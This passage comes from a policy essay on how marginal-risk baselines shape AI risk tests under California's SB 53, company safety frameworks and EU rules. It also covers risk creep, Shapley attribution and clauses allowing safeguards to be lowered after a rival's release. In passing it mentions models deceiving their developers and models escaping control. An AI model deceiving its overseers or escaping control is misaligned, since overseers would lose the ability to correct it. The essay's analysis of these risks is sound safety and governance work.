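B's developer might still want to adopt the doubling rule, since it is clear and judges already use it. With A in the baseline, B's RR would be well below 2, so the developer could report that B does not materially contribute.

But the rule was designed for lawsuits over past injuries, and SB 53 is closer to regulation, which aims to prevent injuries. Judge Jack Weinstein, whom Schachtman Law quotes, drew this distinction for toxic substances. He said an agency may regulate even when the probability of causation is very low, while a court needs more than 50%.

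A rule based on ratios would also give strange results if applied before release. Suppose one model raises a group's chance of success from 40% to 75%, and another raises it from 0.001% to 0.003%. If a success kills 1,000 people, the first model adds 350 expected deaths per attempt and the second adds 0.02, yet only the second has an RR above 2. In the findings, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which suggests it did not intend such a result.

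The developer could point to the word "will" in "will materially contribute" and argue that the contribution must at least be likely. But "will" comes after "a foreseeable and material risk that". An engineer can report a material risk that a bridge will collapse without believing that a collapse is likely.

A low bar for contribution is also easier to accept because the risk must be material. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a group with both models attempts an attack. On a but-for reading, B contributes to a successful attack in 1% of attempts, so the annual risk is 1 in 2,000. If the test includes every attack in which B supplied a vital step, B contributes in 4% of attempts, and the annual risk is 1 in 500. The developer must then decide whether a risk of that size is material, given that the attack could kill 1,000 people. SB 53 doesn't give a figure, but its text doesn't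 require a probability above 50%.

### Forty deaths or sixty

Whether an attack meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also depends on which deaths are counted. Suppose a group could already carry out an attack that would kill 40 people, but with B's expert help the attack would kill 60. The attack is below the threshold if B's developer counts only the 20 extra deaths, but the total could be 60 if the developer counts every death to which B contributed.

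The text supports counting contributions. The developer's activity must "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so the number refers to the people harmed, not to an increase. The act does refer to an increase elsewhere, in a type of critical safety incident where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The main definition has no such wording, though the legislature could have written "more than 50 additional deaths".

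Counting only the increase also works badly when the count includes injuries. Suppose the attack would kill 40 people and seriously injure another 20 without B, but would kill all 60 with B. The number of people killed or seriously injured is 60 in both cases, so the increase is zero even though 20 more people die.

However, B may not have contributed to all 60 deaths. As with the radiation, that depends on how the harm came about. If B helped the attackers make a stronger weapon that exposed everyone to a higher dose, it plausibly contributed to every death. If B only helped them reach a second building, where 20 people died, and the other 40 died exactly as they would have without B, it contributed only to those 20 deaths.

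In the second case, the attack probably falls below the threshold under the act's text. The act requires a contribution to the deaths, and the words "single incident" seem only to limit which deaths can be added together. Someone could argue instead that it is enough that B contributed to an incident that killed 60 people.

The developer's best argument for counting only extra deaths is that the legislature was concerned with marginal risk. The committee's September analysis explained the definition in those terms, and 40 deaths that would have happened anyway are not marginal. This argument has some force, but a committee's explanation is a weak reason to read a word like "additional" into the statute. The case for counting all 60 deaths is fairly strong where B makes the whole attack deadlier, but less certain in the two-building example. In both situations the contribution must also be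 material, so a model that raised the toll from 59 to 60 might not qualify.

The developer also shouldn't compare *expected* deaths with the threshold of 50, because the threshold applies to the size of the incident. In the invented case, B adds 10 expected deaths per attempt in a world that has A, but a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, which is well over the threshold. The low probability matters to whether the risk is material.

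### Putting uplift into a full risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for combining uplift with the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The method treats time as the main resource an attack requires. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an effort as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

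Experts first estimate the risk without the assistant:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success, given that some attackers give up early. The developer repeats the calculation with the value of *p(t)* for attackers who have the assistant, then subtracts the first result from the second.

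Safeguards lower the second result by slowing attackers down. In another invented example, there is one attempt a year, a success kills 1,000 people, and getting past the safeguards doubles the time the work takes. Someone who spends six months therefore gets only as far as they would have in three months without safeguards.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
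|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 24 months | 10% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Expected deaths are 9 a year without the assistant, 33 with an assistant that has no safeguards, and 17 with one that has them. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds 8 expected deaths a year, but its RR is about 1.9, so it would narrowly fail the doubling rule.

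This method uses evidence that a simple success rate leaves out, such as how many days AI saved novices who were growing cells in the laboratory trial. Saving time can matter a great deal if many attackers give up after a month, but not if everyone keeps going until they succeed.

The method still needs a baseline. Clymer and colleagues describe it once as "No AI assistant deployed" and elsewhere as a scenario where "the AI assistant is not deployed". The first phrase suggests a world without any assistant, while the second removes only the one being assessed. If B's developer uses the second, the column for success without the assistant must include whatever attackers can do with A.

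The final threshold can also be read in two ways. In their safety case, they sometimes claim that the assistant does not "pose" risk above a threshold and sometimes that it does not "increase" risk above one. If the threshold were 10 expected deaths a year, the assistant in the example would pass if the threshold applied to the increase of 8 but fail if it applied to the total of 17. The uplift model estimates the increase, so a developer that uses it should set the threshold for the increase too.

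Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. Two of these assumptions matter especially for SB 53. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, which leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant makes an attack look easier. The second is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes. In the case of 40 or 60 deaths, the attack succeeds with or without B, so the model would put B's uplift at zero. The developer could correct this by using a different damage figure for each scenario.

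*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lets more inputs vary. It separates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from each success. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each, and a computer simulation combines them many times. This can produce a statement such as "there is a 5% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

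That form is closer to what SB 53 requires than an average number of deaths, because the act deals with the chance of an event above a certain size. The developer would have to run the simulation for single incidents, since many small attacks could add up to $1 billion in a year without any one being a catastrophe under the act. It would also have to record which simulated incidents B contributed to, because subtracting the results without B from the results with it would leave out attacks in which B supplied a step that A could have supplied.

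## What happens to the test as other models are released

Suppose a rule lets each new model raise a group's chance of success by up to 2 percentage points above what existing tools and models allow. With only search engines and textbooks, the chance is 2%. Ten developers then each release a model that adds 1 point. After the tenth release, the chance is 12%, six times the original, and all ten models have passed.

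The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps or their pace. A developer whose new model would add 5 points can release it as five smaller upgrades that each pass. If ten companies each add a tenth of a point a month, the total rises by a point a month, while each company can truthfully call its own contribution tiny.

A limit expressed as a ratio has the same weakness, and it allows larger increases over time. If each model may multiply the chance by up to 1.2, ten releases at the limit would raise it from 2% to about 12.4%. The first release adds 0.4 points and the tenth adds about 2. A one-point rise also becomes harder to detect as the starting chance grows. By the standard that gave 7,500 people per group for model B, a trial would need about 3,000 per group to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, and about 12,600 to detect a rise from 11% to 12%.

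The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog not noticing that the water is heating up, and think it especially plausible if no regulator or other body tracks the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines, which include existing models, could make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

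The ten equal steps are only an illustration. In the invented case, Model A added 4 points and Model B added 1, and a third model of the same quality might add almost nothing. The total keeps rising only if later models are better than earlier ones or help with different parts of the work.

### Dividing the total between A and B

The two models together raise a group's chance from 2% to 7%, but each model's share of those 5 points depends on which came first. One way to remove the effect of order is to average each model's share over all possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation.

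| Order of release | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| B, then A | 0.5 points | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| Average | 2.25 points | 2.75 points | 5 points |

The shares always add up to the total risk, so none of it is left out or counted twice. B, the more helpful model, gets the larger share even if it was released second. Two identical models would get equal shares. This would be a sensible starting point for a regulator that wanted to divide the cost of a compensation fund between developers.

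The Shapley value is much less useful for deciding whether to release B. Once A is on the market, withholding B prevents 1 point of risk. B's Shapley value is 2.75 because it also averages in the case where B is released before A, which didn't happen.

A model's share of the added risk also shrinks as similar models are released. Suppose ten interchangeable models each raise a group's chance of success from 2% to 6%, and having several of them is no better than having one. Each model's share is a tenth of the 4-point increase, or 0.4 points. A developer could then fall below a threshold just because nine rivals had released equivalent models, which is the problem the calculation was supposed to solve.

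The calculation also needs far more evidence. For two models, it requires the group's chance with neither, with each alone and with both. Ten models have 1,023 possible combinations, and each new release changes every model's share. No developer could run that many trials, so in practice the figures would come from expert guesses. They would still depend on a pre-AI baseline, since the total of 5 points is measured against the group's chance with only search engines and textbooks.

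### Permission to lower safeguards

Other companies' releases can affect a developer's safeguards as well as its risk figures. Three companies' 2025 policies allowed them to apply weaker safeguards to a model if a comparable model lacked the stronger ones.

| Company and version | When the clause applies | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |
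| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk, including its own part, press the US government to act, and stay more cautious than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | None in the clause itself |

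Anthropic's clause could apply before the other developer had released anything, if that developer was on track to pass a threshold "imminently". OpenAI's clause required proof that the release had already happened. OpenAI also promised to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than the other developer.

Having to stay more protective than a rival limits a developer only loosely. Suppose B's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and A's stop 60%. B's developer could lower its rate to 61% and still be more protective. If a newcomer then releases a model that stops 30%, the permitted level drops again. The least careful developer ends up setting the standard for the others, which is the "race to the bottom" that Williams and colleagues describe. OpenAI's condition on overall risk might prevent this if the company measured each reduction against the original level,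 not the previous one.

OpenAI's framework has a second, less conspicuous way to take other models into account. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". This factor always applies, and the duty to announce a change is in a separate clause about adjusting the required level of safeguards. OpenAI may have intended the same conditions to apply to both, but the text doesn't make that clear.

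Google DeepMind's September clause is narrower in one respect, because it concerns security, meaning protection against theft of the model. An earlier version went further, making adoption of the company's protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That version also allowed comparison with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version drops that condition and refers instead to the other models' weaker security.

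Anthropic moved in the opposite direction at first. Its original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI, the British research centre where Williams and colleagues work, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause. Some protections became recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for guarding a model against theft. Anthropic argued that certain commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

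Under the old clause, Anthropic had to provide the safeguard unless a rival's conduct released it. For the measures that are now recommendations, it has no duty until others act. The practical difference was small at first because, according to GovAI, Anthropic was not lowering any protection it already had. But a company relying on the old clause would have had to acknowledge it publicly, while one that never adopts a recommended measure has nothing to announce.

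In the rewrite, Anthropic also promises to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. A careful competitor can therefore raise Anthropic's standard, which a careless one could once have lowered. The promise's effect depends largely on what counts as a "similar cost" and on whether Anthropic can find out what its competitors do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

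OpenAI's position was less settled. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, has no clause on lowering safeguards after a rival's release. For biological and chemical weapons, its test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because 2021 was before ChatGPT, the comparison excludes A and all other modern chatbots.

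The April 2025 clause is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that document. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the text dated back to 2023 and that the company was adding tougher safeguards in the meantime. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework for the structured safety arguments that the company wants before training continues. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 clause seems to have remained in place during those weeks, although OpenAI had recently made its safeguards stricter.

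### Whether the risk would really stay the same

The companies reason that if model A gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a filter on model B can't do much good. OpenAI wrote that a rival's release could "limit the degree" to which its own safeguards reduce risk. Safeguards also cost money, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't use them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

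Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive, then list what would have to be true for lower safeguards to leave the risk of misuse unchanged, assuming that the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know that the other model will help them, and they must be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable. Attackers must also gain nothing from using both models, which Williams and colleagues call unlikely.

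In the invented case, suppose B has a filter that makes it useless to attackers, so a group relies on A and has a 6% chance of succeeding. Removing the filter raises this to 7%. Half of that extra percentage point comes from B being slightly better than A, and half from using the two together. If the models were equally good and added nothing to each other, the filter would make no difference to a group that knew about A.

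Now suppose that one group in five doesn't know A will help. With the filter, those groups have only search engines and textbooks, and their chance is 2%. The average across all groups is 5.2%. Without the filter, the groups that know A will help have a 7% chance and the others have 6.5%, for an average of 6.9%. Removing the filter adds 1.7 points instead of 1, although A is on the market throughout. The arithmetic is the same if those groups know A will help but can't get it to run.

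Williams and colleagues give the example of attackers who choose a model because it is famous, not because it is the most dangerous. A large company that lowers its safeguards to match those of an obscure competitor may therefore give dangerous help to people who had never heard of the competitor.

The company first has to establish that the other model is as capable and less protected. Companies find it hard to establish capability even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. A company that relies on a competitor's press releases and published scores knows even less, and some of those claims may be exaggerated.

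The argument is weaker again for dangers that don't come from a determined attacker. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the number of people hurt depends on how many use it, and a second chatbot with the same flaw exposes more people. For loss of control, a rival model's risk adds to that of one's own model instead of replacing it. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

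A company's safeguards may also have effects beyond its own model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the thinking behind Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, describes a hope that governments would treat voluntary practices as a floor for regulation. On that view, a filter on B is worth having even if it barely slows attackers today, because legislators can see from it that such a filter is practical. A calculation that counts only attacks omits this benefit, which is speculative.

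### Other people's conduct as an excuse

Some people object to the whole argument on moral grounds. If two laboratories work on dangerous viruses, and each is so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, the first can't excuse itself by pointing to the second. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

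The laboratory example is a good reply to the excuse that someone else poses the same danger, but it doesn't count against measuring marginal risk. Together the two laboratories have a 1.99% monthly chance of causing a pandemic. The first adds 0.99 percentage points even with the second in the baseline, so it would fail a marginal test too. The arithmetic partly supports the excuse only when one source of danger can substitute for another, as A can for B.

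Biology also has a case where people do accept the comparison. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already study a virus, people may think one more adds fairly little risk. But those laboratories work under strict official oversight, and frontier AI developers mostly don't.

Another version of the objection starts from the small number of frontier developers, between three and ten. If their risks added up, each would account for between a tenth and a third of the total, and even a tenth of a serious chance of human extinction is unacceptable. One reply is that this division exaggerates what each developer adds. When any one of them could cause the catastrophe, removing one changes the total risk little, as in the earlier example where a third developer added less than 3 percentage points to a risk of about 89%. Developers also use similar technology, so their failures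 may happen together. However, an extra competitor may push the others to take more risks.

The clauses above give the argument from small increments a formal role in safety decisions, whatever the people who apply them believe. The objection to that argument therefore applies even if nobody builds advanced AI on the grounds that it adds little risk, which is another possible reply. Developers may well be motivated instead by a belief that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome.

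The objection seems hardest to answer on coordination, because a marginal figure is calculated with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. With both models on the market, withdrawing B alone would prevent 1 point of risk, withdrawing A alone would prevent half a point, and withdrawing both would prevent 5 points. Two developers who each looked only at their own figure would never discover that agreeing to withdraw both models would prevent more than three times the sum of their separate figures.

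How easy that agreement would be depends on what the developers want. If the danger is so great that each would rather stop as long as the other does too, they mainly need to build trust. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If each would profit from going ahead whatever the other did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise without enforcement probably won't hold.

### Releases that nobody can take back

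A closed model can later drop out of the baseline. If A's developer withdraws A or repairs its filter, a group without B falls back to a 2% chance, and B's contribution rises from 1 percentage point to 4.5. B's risk assessment is then badly wrong, even though B hasn't changed.

Few rules address how later changes to other models affect the test. OpenAI's May 2026 framework provides for an updated report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act when there are reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This could cover a competitor withdrawing its model, but the examples given are further training, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and a serious incident. A company that includes a rival's model in its baseline should watch for the rival's improvements, since they can remove its justification for accepting its own model's risks.

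Once an open-weight model enters the baseline, it stays there, because its developer can't withdraw or repair the copies people already have. If A were an open-weight model, the 6% chance would be a permanent minimum for every group able to run it. Later models could raise that figure, but no company or government could lower it by acting on models alone.

The release of gpt-oss shows how the baseline can gradually rise. OpenAI justified the release partly by the model's small lead over existing open-weight models. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline the next developer could use. If that developer's model is also only a little better, the same argument will justify releasing it, and then the one after that.

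How quickly this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards can prevent harm. Suppose there is one attack attempt a year, a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and B's filter lowers the chance of success from 7% to 6%. The filter prevents 10 expected deaths a year until someone releases an open-weight model that gives the same help as B. That comes to 10 expected deaths in total if the lag is a year, or 2.5 if it is three months.

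The filter is still useful, because the months it gains also give people time to improve defences, such as checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA. After the lag has passed, it continues to work against any attackers who can't run an open-weight model themselves.

### How European rules compare models

The European Union has two rules on comparisons with other models. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice describes how to meet them.

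Williams and colleagues think the Code allows a developer to compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They are less sure whether a developer may do the same for safety measures, such as filters and refusals. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. Someone able to steal B's parameters and run them can certainly download and run an open-weight model, so the conditions about knowledge and easy switching are likely to hold. Those conditions are much less likely to hold for a novice who types questions into a website.

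The Code also has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lets the company skip a six-monthly update to a model's report if the model falls into that category. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, includes a section on the category in a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code. Asking whether a new model is as safe as another is better than asking whether equally dangerous help is already available, but the answer is reassuring only if the other model was safe enough to begin with. The April 2024 draft of SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring the older model to be harmless or to have an exemption.

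The AI Act compares a model with others to decide whether its developer has these duties. As Maldonado explains, the act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The act also defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission can change the thresholds as hardware and algorithms become more efficient.

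If B is as capable as A and both are among the most advanced models, a marginal test makes B look harmless. The AI Act covers both, even though each has an equally capable rival.

However, a developer can escape the rules by falling behind. A model that takes a novice from 2% to 6.5% today will give the same help in four years, but by then much better models may exist, and its developer may be able to show that it is no longer close to the most advanced. Maldonado favours such a moving definition because it keeps the rules focused on a small number of exceptional models. That is a reasonable aim if the most advanced models are the main source of new danger. It is less suited to a danger that depends on a model passing a certain level of skill in virology, since that level doesn't rise when better models appear.

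### Ways to keep the baseline from drifting

No rule handles every case well. The table applies five rules to B and to an exact copy of A, with A already on the market. Where a rule needs a limit, it is set at 2 points, and the group's total chance is capped at 6.5%.

| Rule | B | Exact copy of A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with everything on the market | Passes, 1 point | Passes, 0 points | Small additions accumulate |
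| Compare with the tools of a fixed date | Fails, 4.5 points | Fails, 4 points | Burdens a model that changes nothing |
| Exclude foundation models as public sources, as in SB 53 | A doesn't excuse B's information | A doesn't excuse the copy's information | Covers only information |
| Cap the total | Fails, 7% | Passes, 6% | Favours whoever releases first |
| Report two baselines | Reports 4.5 and 1 | Reports 4 and 0 | Takes two measurements and decides nothing |

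**Fixing the baseline at a set date**, as OpenAI does by using 2021 tools, means that a rival's release can't make B look safer and that a series of increasingly capable models will eventually fail the test. The drawback is that a copy of A must have the safeguards A should have had, even if the copy gives attackers nothing new. Biology students who use the copy will get refusals, while attackers simply use A. This drawback is clearest when A is an open-weight model. If A is closed, safeguards on the copy are more useful, because A's developer may later fix it, and an unprotected copy would then keep the dangerous help available.

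A fixed baseline date also doesn't prevent every kind of accumulation. Suppose each of the ten models at the start of this section helps with a different part of the work and adds 1 point when used alone. Each would stay within a 2-point limit measured against the tools of 2021, but the group that used all ten would still reach 12%. Evaluators would have to test the models together to catch this.

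California's SB 53 excludes foundation models from the public sources in its baseline, which provides some of the benefit of a fixed date without having to choose one. Instructions don't count as public just because many chatbots give them. But the baseline still changes as people publish new papers and post models' answers online, and other models may re-enter the comparison when a developer assesses whether its own model's contribution is material. The exclusion also doesn't help with harm that an AI agent does by itself.

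**A cap on the total** is the only one of the five that directly limits the total chance of harm, which is what most people care about. With a cap of 6.5%, the series of ten would stop after the fourth release, when the chance reached 6%. The cap would also treat A and B very unequally. Either could be released alone, but whichever came first would use up nearly all of the cap, and the second could not be released unless the first one's safeguards improved.

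A cap therefore needs a public authority to divide the permitted risk among companies, and that authority would need estimates of absolute risk, which are much harder to make than comparisons. A single open-weight release could also push the combined risk over the cap, and only stronger defences outside the models could bring it back under. Until then, every later model would fail the test, including harmless ones, unless the rule exempted models that add no risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which suggests starting on those defences early.

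If B's developer used two baselines, it would report both 4.5 points and 1 point, and the gap between them would show how much of B's help A already provides. If later developers reported a growing first number and a steady second one, readers could see that the risk was gradually increasing. Neither number shows the 5 points that A and B add together, so a careful developer would also test a group that had both models.

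The main drawback of reporting two figures is the difficulty of measurement. The second figure needs a much larger trial than the first, and most developers would have to rely on expert estimates or comparisons of test scores for it. Reporting both figures also doesn't settle whether to release the model. A developer could publish both and then act on whichever it preferred, although it would have to do so openly.

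All of these rules would work better if the leading companies followed the same one. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argued, as others have, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal didn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. It also wouldn't bind developers that stayed out, and a single open-weight release from one of them could raise the baseline for everyone in the agreement.
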